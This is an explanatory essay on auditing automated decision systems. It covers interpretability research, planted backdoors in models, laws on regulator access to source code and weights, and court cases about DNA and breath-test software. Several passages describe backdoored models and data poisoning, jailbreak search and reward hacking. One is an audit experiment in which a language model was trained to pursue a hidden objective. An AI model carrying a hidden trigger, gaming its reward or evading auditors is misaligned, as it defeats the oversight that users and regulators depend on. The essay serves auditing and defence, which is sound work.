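| Postcode group (p) | Long tenure (t) | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Score if the −2 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
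| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Living in the postcode group raises the score by 1 for applicants with short tenure and lowers it by 1 for applicants with long tenure. No single weight shows this reversal. Both weights on postcode are +1, so a reader might conclude that the postcode always helps. The −2 applies to h₂, which depends on tenure as much as on postcode. To find the reversal, the reader has to trace postcode through both units and notice that h₂ responds to it only when tenure is long.

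The program would normally load the weights from a separate file. If someone changed the −2 in that file to 0, the employer would start interviewing applicants who have both characteristics, and the source code would stay the same.

An auditor also can't rank the inputs by the size of their weights. Doubling both weights going into h₁ and halving the weight coming out of it would leave every score unchanged.

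Testing this network is easier than reading it, because there are only four possible kinds of applicant. But if half the applicants in a paired test had long tenure, the two opposite effects of postcode would cancel out in the average result.

### Models that a person can read

A small decision tree can represent the same policy in a form that anyone can follow:

- If the applicant lives in the postcode group, interview them only if their tenure is short.
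- If the applicant lives elsewhere, interview them only if their tenure is long.

A reader can see the reversal at once and ask the employer to justify it.

A scorecard is another readable model. It gives each characteristic a fixed number of points and adds them up:

score = a·p + b·t + c

Here, living in the postcode group changes the score by a, whatever the applicant's tenure. No choice of a, b, c and cutoff can reproduce the employer's decisions, because living there would have to raise some applicants' scores and lower others'. A designer who wanted that policy would have to add a separate line for applicants with both characteristics, which a reader of the code would see.

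The French benefits agency's models were relatively easy to interpret. Rotterdam's model was much harder, even though a person could read any one of its 500 decision trees. A postcode might raise the total in some trees and lower it in others, depending on dozens of other answers.

Even a short scorecard has limits as evidence. An auditor can read from it how many points a postcode is worth, but needs data on who lives there to learn whether the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity.

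### Features, units and learned proxies

In the worked network, information about postcode is spread over both units, and each unit also carries information about tenure. Researchers call this a distributed representation. It makes large networks hard to read, although this network is small enough to untangle. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network's internal activity tracks, such as whether a text is in Russian.

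A 2022 paper summarized in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of the company's research on how models work internally, examines networks that seem to pack many unrelated concepts into a single unit. One well-known unit in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more features than units stores the features in overlapping combinations.

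Suppose a neural network uses two internal values to represent three job skills, with nursing as (1, 0), driving as (0, 1) and teaching as (−1, −1). Neither value stands for a single skill, since each is nonzero for two of the three, but together they identify the skill of anyone who has only one. For someone with all three skills, the values sum to (0, 0), the same as for someone with none. This scheme works well only if few people have several skills.

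An auditor who wanted to know whether a résumé tool uses gender might find no unit that responds only to gender. Switching off a unit that responds to gender could also disturb how the tool handles job titles or dates.

A network can also learn proxies that no programmer specified. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated why early training versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The model's internal activity indicated that it took subtle cues in the messages as signs that the user's first language was not English. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne.

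This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the users' messages into English but left the replies in the original language. Nobody had written a rule for guessing a user's first language, so a search of the code would not have revealed the problem. A hiring tool could similarly learn to treat an applicant's phrasing as a proxy for nationality if the two were correlated in past decisions.

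### What interpretability research can explain

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behavior from its internals. In a 2025 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the field's goal as a highly precise "MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Research from 2023 was far from that goal. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could explain it. Researchers at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of units, even by their most generous measure.

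Researchers then tried to undo the presumed superposition by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the first one's activity down into a larger number of separate features. In 2024 Anthropic extracted many interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. But a list of features doesn't show how the model combines them to reach a decision.

An explanation can also look convincing and be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods of the time detected "activity" related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks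 with random weights, which have learned nothing. An auditor can guard against this by running the same method on a random network. If the explanations look equally good for both networks, they are not evidence about the trained network.

The largest research teams have since lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now favors work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

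Lindsey also argues that internals are becoming more important because newer language models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning first. Auditors can learn a lot from written reasoning, but an auditor who reads only the text may see less of how a newer model reached its answer.

The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to investigate the Russian replies is a natural language autoencoder. It starts from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of numbers representing the model's activity at one point in a text, and describes it in words. The second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery more accurate, which the researchers measure as follows:

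variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

A score of 0 means the recovery is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The method scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation, which could include something that influenced a decision.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers found that descriptions usually got the theme right even when the details were wrong. They also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behavior. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, they edited a description of its activity to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", converted the edited text back into numbers and altered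 the model's activity to match. The change had the intended effect about half the time. These descriptions give an auditor good hypotheses to test by changing the input.

Other tools are narrower. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect one kind of misbehavior, cheating on a task to earn the reward. Such a tool can be useful without a full explanation of the model, but it doesn't explain the model's other behavior.

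Some researchers think it is too early to give up on full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published through the company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that networks have seemed hard to understand mostly because of older designs and weak tools. He retrained the image model that had once seemed hopeless, keeping its size and data the same but making ordinary improvements to its design. He could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the units in the new version's last layer, while almost none of those in the original's had made sense.

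Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of units in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. These estimates count a unit's positive and negative activity separately, and he cautions that they depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work in a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the work applies to models whose designs are secret.

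If Cammarata is right, auditors will find it much easier to learn what each unit does, but they will still have to work out how the units combine. In the worked network, knowing that h₂ is active only for applicants with both characteristics isn't enough to tell whom the employer interviews.

### Backdoors that even the weights don't reveal

Someone who trains a model can also hide a behavior in it on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a rejection into an approval by changing the application slightly. The company could then charge customers to tell them what tiny adjustment to make to the amount they request. The bank's accuracy tests would not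 detect the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right adjustment.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about such backdoors. The first is that someone can add a backdoor to any model so that an auditor who can only send queries, and who lacks the key, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree.

The second result covers auditors who have the weights and the training data as well. Let h be an honestly trained model, h′ a model with a backdoor, and D any efficient test that examines a model and flags it if it seems to have a backdoor. Then:

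|P(D flags h′) − P(D flags h)| ≤ a negligible amount

The test flags honest models almost exactly as often as altered ones, so its verdict is useless. The result depends on four conditions:

- The auditor has a realistic amount of computing time. An auditor with unlimited time could find the backdoor.
- Certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One version of the proof relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and another on finding a hidden cluster in a random network.
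- The model belongs to one of two simple types that use randomly chosen features. The proof doesn't cover large language models.
- The attacker controls the random numbers used in training. The attacker can otherwise follow the agreed training method on the agreed data.

This result is more worrying for an auditor than Rice's theorem because it describes particular models with backdoors that no feasible check can distinguish from models without them. Testing a model from outside fails to detect these backdoors too. Ordinary bias can still be detected when it affects many applicants, because the disparity shows up in the outputs.

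The bank could prevent this attack, without needing to detect it, by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the company had used them. Kroll and colleagues recommended similar protection for lotteries. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works only if the bank specifies the training method and merely rents the computers. If the company also chooses the method, the bank has much less to check.

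An attacker who can't control the random numbers may instead poison the training data by adding examples whose labels follow a secret rule, a simpler attack that leaves more for an auditor to find. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if the labels are the only way the rule gets into the model, an auditor who has the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The attack only works if training can learn the rule from those examples, so the auditor can learn it by repeating the training.

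In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor that worked for the attacker also prevented reconstruction. However, the auditor needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and may not find any even with the weights.

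## Trade secrets and the law on access to source code

An auditor usually needs a company's consent or a legal power to read its code or weights. Companies that refuse tend to give four reasons: the code is commercially valuable, publishing it would help attackers, it could expose users' private data, and people would game the rules if they knew them. These are mainly arguments against publication, and showing the same material to an auditor in confidence raises fewer problems.

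### What confidentiality changes

A competitor that obtained a company's code might save years of work. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, if its secrecy gives it commercial value, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Code that an auditor reads under a duty of confidence can still meet this test. The EU's trade secrets directive also leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose secrets to public authorities, so a company cannot use trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information from a regulator with the power to demand it.

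The auditor could still leak the code. Casper and colleagues argue that safeguards can reduce this risk to about the level that AI developers already accept from their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. They offer no measurements, and they acknowledge that developers may find it harder to enforce the rules on visiting auditors than on employees. They also suggest that developers may want secrecy because a thorough audit could reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose them to lawsuits.

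The commercial value of source code also varies. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X released its ranking code in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone, including competitors, reuse it. A social network's users and data may be worth more than its ranking code.

The security argument against publishing source code is that attackers could search it for flaws. According to TechNews, Musk said that X would publish its codebase only after staff had checked it for vulnerabilities. But X later published the ranking weights that it had first withheld on security grounds, so either the danger was smaller than X had implied or X was willing to accept it. The argument is much stronger for the learned weights of a powerful AI model, because anyone who copies them can train the model further. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples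 almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An auditor can avoid creating this risk by working on the developer's computers without taking a copy.

Privacy is a better reason to restrict access to data than to code, which normally contains no personal information. Confidential review helps protect privacy, but the auditor still sees the records. Governments can also disclose records by accident, as Rotterdam did with welfare records.

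People can game a rule when they can change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure. A French parent can't change a teenager's age to lower a risk score, but anyone who knew how the older French model treated emails to the agency could have kept their score down by sending one every few weeks. Secrecy prevented that, but it also hid a questionable rule from people who might have objected to it. Agencies disagree about how serious the risk is. Denmark's welfare agency withheld details of its fraud models partly to prevent gaming, while the French agency published the weights of its 2026 model. An auditor who keeps the rule confidential creates almost no risk of gaming, provided the published report doesn't reveal it.

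### Agencies that cannot inspect what they buy

When a government agency buys software, secrecy can keep even the agency from knowing how the software makes decisions. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* cites a study of 157 uses of AI by US federal agencies. Nearly half of those uses came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them.

Public records laws often don't provide access to source code. The US Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency controls, and a vendor that licenses software to the government often keeps control of the source code. Even if the agency controls it, the law exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. The Supreme Court broadened that exemption in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Some agencies also promise vendors that they won't treat the software as an ordinary public record.

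An agency in this position can't check the vendor's claims or explain a decision to the person it affects. It has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The Knight Institute essay proposes that agencies consider a vendor's openness as well as price, and that they make data sharing a condition of the contract. An agency could also reserve the right to test each new version and to show the code to an auditor.

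The essay argues that confidential verification, which Kroll and colleagues recommend, should not replace public disclosure, because it can reassure people that an agency followed its rules but gives them no say in what the rules should be. This objection is stronger for a welfare agency than for a private company, because citizens are supposed to be able to debate and change the rules their government applies to them.

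### Google's argument and the lobbying that followed

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have given authorities access to source code in some circumstances. In response, Google made the claim described earlier, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance.

Google has a good case if "performance" means how well a system does its job. An auditor who wants to know how often a résumé tool rejects qualified applicants will learn more by running the tool than by reading its code. But "always" is too strong, because the AI Act also covers matters such as cybersecurity and record-keeping, and a tool can give good answers while its code has a security hole.

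Casper and colleagues argue that black-box results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and that such tests can't distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. These objections apply to relying on black-box tests alone, and they don't show that source code is the best supplement. Much of Casper and colleagues' own emphasis is on access to weights.

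Other companies and industry groups opposed the provision. ZPP's *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021) called the source-code requirement disproportionate as drafted. In June 2025, when the EU was considering how to simplify the Act, the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025) and its German counterpart Bitkom (2025) asked for the provision to be removed. The following month, Google warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could chill the development of AI in Europe. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed many of the Act's duties but kept the source-code provision.

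### Article 74 as a procedure

The AI Act classifies some uses of AI, including hiring, as high-risk. Article 74 gives powers over these systems to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale comply with EU law. The European Commission's *Article 74*, which shows the text as consolidated on July 27, 2026, makes source code a last resort:

1. The provider gives the authority full access to the system's documentation and to the datasets used for training, validation and testing. The authority may ask only for what is relevant and necessary to its task. Where appropriate, and with security safeguards, it can get access through an API or another remote tool.
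2. The authority tests or audits the system and checks what it can from the provider's data and documents.
3. The authority can then make a reasoned request for the source code, but only if two conditions hold. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted the methods in step 2 or found them insufficient.
4. The authority must keep whatever it obtains confidential.

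This order protects trade secrets better than it protects privacy, since the datasets, which may contain personal information, come before the code.

In *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point out that the Act gives no examples of when access to code is necessary. Suppose an authority runs the 1,000-pair test described earlier and finds that a résumé tool favors white-sounding names. The test is enough to establish that names affect decisions, but the authority has a much better case for access to the code if it has to determine whether the provider built the safeguards described in its documents. Even then, a provider that wanted to delay could propose another round of tests.

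The authorities also have powers that don't depend on the provider's cooperation. According to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, general EU product law lets them make unannounced inspections, acquire products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act allows them to use these powers remotely, but doesn't define what that means. An authority that poses as a customer can test a system before the provider knows about the investigation, so it is harder for the provider to prepare special answers.

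Article 74 of the EU AI Act mentions source code but not weights. An authority that obtains only a neural network's source code could learn little about the system's decisions. Annex VII, by contrast, lets the bodies that certify some systems before sale request access to trained models and their parameters. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act gives the Commission a separate power to request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that supports broad access, reports that draft rules for using this power also list model weights.

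None of this yet helps an authority that wants to examine a résumé tool. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules on high-risk systems begin to apply on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The 2027 date covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and was originally August 2, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until the rules apply, an authority can hardly argue that it needs the code to check whether a tool meets them. The Commission says its enforcement powers over the most advanced general-purpose models did take effect on August 2, 2026.

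The Omnibus also gives new powers to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the office alone supervises AI systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For example, it would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on one of its own models, but not one that an independent company built on the same model.

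The AI Office can request documents, data or source code informally or by a binding decision. A company may decline an informal request, but the office can enforce a binding decision with penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The office can also inspect premises, question staff, bring in outside experts and order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. The power to order access and explanations doesn't have the two conditions that apply to source code, so companies may dispute whether the office can use it to get code without testing first.

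### Explanations and live demonstrations

The Digital Services Act does not require the Commission to exhaust black-box testing before it demands an explanation of a platform's algorithms or access to them. Under Article 40, a very large platform must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms if the Commission asks. Article 69 lets the Commission inspect a platform's premises and require access to its algorithms and explanations of them. Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms when it monitors compliance.

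Section 100 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 allows the regulator, Ofcom, to require a company to generate new information as well as hand over what it has. Ofcom can also require remote access to see algorithms operating in real time, including during a test or demonstration. It then sees the system with its current weights and configuration, rather than an outdated copy. However, the company gets at least seven days' notice before it has to provide remote access, and a demonstration it has prepared may not be representative. Ofcom could reduce this risk by choosing the inputs itself and repeating some of them through ordinary accounts.

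When the Ada Lovelace Institute examined the British plans in 2021, it considered code audits useful for learning what designers intended and what a machine-learning system was trained to optimize. But it noted that individual engineers at large companies rarely understand how all parts of the platform work. It also suggested that a regulator, unlike outside researchers, could compel a platform to build a custom API for testing. It recommended combining technical audits with interviews and internal documents.

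### The disputes over X's algorithm

The Commission has combined these methods in its investigation of X. In January 2025 it requested internal documents about the recommendation system and recent changes to it, and ordered X to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year. It also requested access to some of X's commercial APIs to examine directly how posts spread and how X moderated them. A year later it extended the investigation to X's adoption of a recommendation system based on Grok.

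In July 2025 X said that French prosecutors had requested its recommendation algorithm and real-time data about users' posts for a criminal investigation, and that it had refused. It called the investigation politically motivated and objected to the experts it said would examine the material. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. Confidentiality doesn't resolve an objection to the reviewers themselves, so a regulator may also need to show that the reviewers are independent.

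X's dispute over its €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act concerns the platform's verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, not its source code, so the outcome may not reveal much about how a court would treat a demand for the algorithm. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's compliance plan in July. X has six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has said it will join Musk's effort to overturn the fine.

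### Trade agreements

Governments have also limited their own power to demand source code through clauses in trade agreements. The Knight Institute essay describes these clauses as broad protections for source code and algorithms, and attributes them to lobbying by technology companies. The clauses have important exceptions.

Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars governments from requiring access to a foreign company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. A regulator or court may still require the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if it protects the code from unauthorized disclosure. Chapter 19 doesn't apply to government procurement, so a public agency can still demand access in its contracts.

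A procedure like Article 74 would fit this exception fairly well, because the authority has to make a reasoned request about a particular system and keep the code confidential. A rule requiring every foreign software company to publish its code before selling its products would not fit. The word "specific" might also rule out routine inspection of every product by a regulator before sale, but this is less clear.

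The trade agreement between the EU and the UK has a similar ban, with exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators responsible for online safety. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in negotiations at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies.

### Escrow, reading rooms and protective orders

Owners and auditors can often agree on something between full publication and no access. In escrow, the owner deposits its code with a neutral third party, which releases it only in agreed circumstances, such as a regulator's request. This prevents the owner from rewriting the code after a complaint, as long as it deposits every version. For a system that learns from data, the deposit must also include the weights and configuration.

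Escrow is harder if a product contains other companies' software. In 2005 North Carolina began requiring voting-machine makers to put their software in escrow. The manufacturer Diebold left the state's market, saying it couldn't supply the code for third-party software such as Microsoft Windows. A workable escrow rule therefore has to specify what happens to components the supplier doesn't own.

Courts use protective orders, which restrict who may see evidence and what they may do with it. The model order for patent cases in the federal court for Northern California requires the owner to provide source code on a secure computer in a secure room with no internet connection. The other side's experts can't copy the code, but they can request printouts of limited portions. The order also bars people who have seen the code from certain patent work for two years, to prevent them from exploiting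 what they learned.

The usefulness of such access depends on its terms. *State v. Pickett*, decided by a New Jersey appeals court in 2021, concerned TrueAllele, a program of about 170,000 lines that analyzes mixtures of DNA. Its maker had offered the defense's expert a read-only inspection, with handwritten notes allowed and a $1 million liability for mishandling the material. At ten lines an hour, one person would need about eight and a half years of full-time work to read the program. The court instead ordered access under a protective order. An expert who can run and search the code can concentrate on the relevant parts, which is much more practical than reading it all on a screen.

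AI developers could let auditors work in a secure room at the developers' offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They also point to financial auditors, who see sensitive records under confidentiality agreements, professional standards and rules against conflicts of interest. The comparison suggests that confidential access is feasible, but financial auditors also have legal backing that most auditors of algorithms still lack.

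Remote access can be almost as thorough. An auditor can send instructions that run on a model's weights and receive the results without being able to copy the weights. In another design, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits them for the owner to run on the real model and data. This protects the real data while the auditor writes the tests, but it requires the same trust in the owner as the owner-run sandboxes described earlier.

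A blanket ban on sharing a model's weights would block some harmless requests and permit some risky ones. Casper and colleagues explain that a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous to share, while some results calculated from the weights could allow an auditor to reconstruct them. They recommend a process in which developers can object to particular requests and have someone else decide.

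## What access to code and weights finds that input testing misses

Giving auditors code or weights is worth the cost and risk only if it helps them find faults that testing would miss. Casper and colleagues argue that it does. They base this on a review of other people's research, much of which concerns image classifiers and language models rather than hiring or welfare tools.

Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm-auditing company, answered each of their five criticisms of black-box access in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. She conceded that three were true but denied that they were flaws.

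### Five criticisms and a reply

Testers can miss rare failures because they have to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which typical tests missed backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures. On language models, this search can produce strings of gibberish that nobody would think to type. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by searching on a model with public weights, then trying the same strings on the closed models. An auditor without a model's weights can therefore get some of the benefit, but only when an attack found on another model also works on that one.

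O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she uses all the historical data she can get from the company, directly or through a regulator, and looks at how the system treated real people. This works well for a welfare model with years of decisions behind it, because real files contain odd job histories and missing fields that an auditor might not think to invent. It doesn't help with a system that nobody has used yet or a failure that nobody has triggered, and the 3/n bound applies to recorded decisions too. The records also can't replace a paired test, since no two real applicants differ only in their names.

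Her method also requires more access than "black-box" suggests. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for how to investigate AI incidents, classifies a system's logs as grey-box access, which an outsider can get only with the owner's cooperation. The rest of this dispute is factual and depends on how often a system's failures show up in its records, which varies by system.

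Casper and colleagues also object that black-box tests can't separate a model from the filters around it. O'Neil agrees, but she thinks the purpose of an audit is to decide whether something is going wrong, not where. In her view, an auditor who shows that an algorithm treats Black patients badly has done the job. But the location of a fault can affect the verdict. In the Instacart test, for example, a regulator could not have told from the prices whether to hold Instacart or the retailer responsible.

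Casper and colleagues and O'Neil also disagree about whether an audit should help with repairs. According to Casper and colleagues, the main remedy black-box testing offers is training the model on the examples it got wrong, which can leave the underlying problem in place. O'Neil considers repair an engineer's job. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find more of them, or to find only the fixable ones.

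The two sides agree about most of the facts on explanations. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that black-box methods often misidentify which inputs caused a decision, that a dishonest owner can exploit these methods to make harmful decisions look innocent, and that language models' accounts of their own reasoning tend to be inaccurate. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and would rather test for harm. But auditors can't always avoid explanations, because some laws entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision, and somebody then has to check whether it is accurate. White-box access helps with this less than one might hope, given the state of interpretability research.

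The remaining criticism is that black-box results can mislead, because a system might pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. O'Neil doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system *consistently* passes a good set of tests. There is now some evidence on whether a system that passes will continue to treat people fairly.

### Bias that an input test missed

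*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tests language models on simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses. It compares a standard paired test with one that removes or neutralizes the words signaling a person's gender or race and changes the model's internal activity instead.

They first calculated a steering vector, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to a concept such as gender. Then they moved the activity along it:

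h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's activity on one case. Subtracting ρv̂ removes the part of h in the gender direction, and λ sets how far to push the result toward male or female. Suppose h is (3, 4) and only the first number represents gender. The subtraction gives (0, 4), and the auditor then runs the model with (1, 4) and (−1, 4). If the credit decision changes, it depends on the model's representation of gender.

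This test consistently found that decisions depended substantially on protected traits, even where the standard test showed little or no bias. One likely reason is that a model can infer gender from proxies such as occupation.

Manipulating a model's internals might also put it into a state that no real application would produce, so the auditor needs to confirm the result by testing inputs. Cyberey and colleagues changed the input text in a different way and found bias that the standard test had missed. A better input test could therefore have found the problem, but the white-box test gave the auditor a reason to look for one.

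### A DNA program that discarded evidence

New York City's crime lab used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool in about 1,350 cases, starting in 2011. It analyzed mixtures of several people's DNA, such as a sample from a gun that many people had handled. For each suspect it calculated a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | suspect contributed) / P(evidence | suspect did not contribute)

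The program calculated a ratio at each of 15 locations in the genome and multiplied the ratios together. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect, and one below 1 counts in the suspect's favor.

The lab refused for years to let defense experts see the code. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that Judge Valerie Caproni ruled the code relevant in July 2016, in a gun possession case called *U.S. v. Johnson*. She was the first judge to order the lab to hand it over, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. The program had calculated a ratio of 156 for one gun in the case and 66 million for another.

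Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist, reviewed the code for the defense and found a function that the lab had not disclosed. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) explains how it worked. At each location, the program added up the frequencies of the observed DNA variants in each of four population groups. If the total reached 97% in any group, the program dropped the location from the calculation, whether the evidence there helped the defense or the prosecution.

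Suppose 14 locations give a combined ratio of 40 and the last gives 0.2. The full ratio is 40 × 0.2 = 8, which the lab would have described as "limited" support for the prosecution. Without the last location it is 40, or "moderate" support.

Matthews and colleagues ran the program with the function switched on and off. It discarded data in 104 of the 439 mixtures from the lab's own validation study. They report that it tended to push ratios the wrong way, up for people whose DNA wasn't in the mixture and down for people whose DNA was. But it rarely changed whether a result counted as a match. In 28,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed, using 40 of the affected mixtures, the function created five false matches and removed four. Adams and two defense lawyers are among the paper's authors. The lab has said that its change to the program didn't affect the method, and it still defends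 the science.

Input testing had already raised suspicions. Richard Torres, an attorney at New York's Legal Aid Society, recounts that a colleague wrote a program meant to do the same calculations and ran it on the lab's validation data. The two programs often agreed, but when they didn't, the lawyers couldn't tell which one was wrong until the code was reviewed.

The lab could have learned more from testing than any outsider. In 2011 it discovered a mathematical problem, took the program offline and recoded parts of it. ProPublica reports that the lab then did a "performance check" but no full validation study, and didn't tell the state commission that oversaw the lab. If the lab had rerun all 439 mixtures on the old and new versions, the differences would probably have been obvious.

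### An error in a breath test

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) concerned the Alcotest, a machine that police used to measure drivers' blood alcohol. The manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to supply the source code, so a retired judge appointed by the court to hear the evidence relied on black-box tests with samples of known strength and found the machine reliable. Draeger later joined the case, and two independent organizations examined the code.

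The machine measured each breath sample twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, so two samples gave four readings. If these differed too much, the driver gave a third sample, which made six readings. The programmer had reserved memory for only four, so the program then corrupted the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading was the lowest of the six, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

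Suppose the first sample reads about 0.11, the second reads 0.081 by infrared and 0.079 by fuel cell, and the third reads 0.082 and 0.083. The machine should take the lowest reading from the samples that agree and truncate it to two decimal places, which gives 0.07. With the error, it reports 0.08, which is New Jersey's legal limit.

Draeger's own expert identified this error, and the programmer admitted it. The independent reviewers also missed a formula that could raise the fuel-cell reading to compensate for the cell's age. The court learned of the formula from the programmer and decided it was scientifically sound. A defense expert alleged thousands of programming errors, but of the four main issues the court examined, only the memory error could produce a wrong result.

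Ordinary tests would probably have missed the memory error, because repeated samples of the same solution normally agree and so never lead to a third test. A tester could have triggered it with samples of different strengths. O'Neil's approach could also have worked, because the machine's printed reports listed all six readings correctly. An auditor who knew the rule and recalculated the result for enough real drivers would eventually have found a mismatch.

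The court saw "considerable force" in the argument that how a machine works matters little if it measures known samples correctly. It still allowed the code review because of the defendants' constitutional rights. Afterward, it cited the machine's good black-box results as evidence against any fundamental defect.

### Searching language models for planted behavior

Neither court case shows what the same auditors would have found with less access. Researchers can study this by planting a fault in a model and controlling what the auditors see.

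In the best-known experiment of this kind, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that grades a model's answers during training (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). Four teams then looked for problems without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three of them found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

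Four teams are too few to measure the value of access. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the query-only team. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two they needed.

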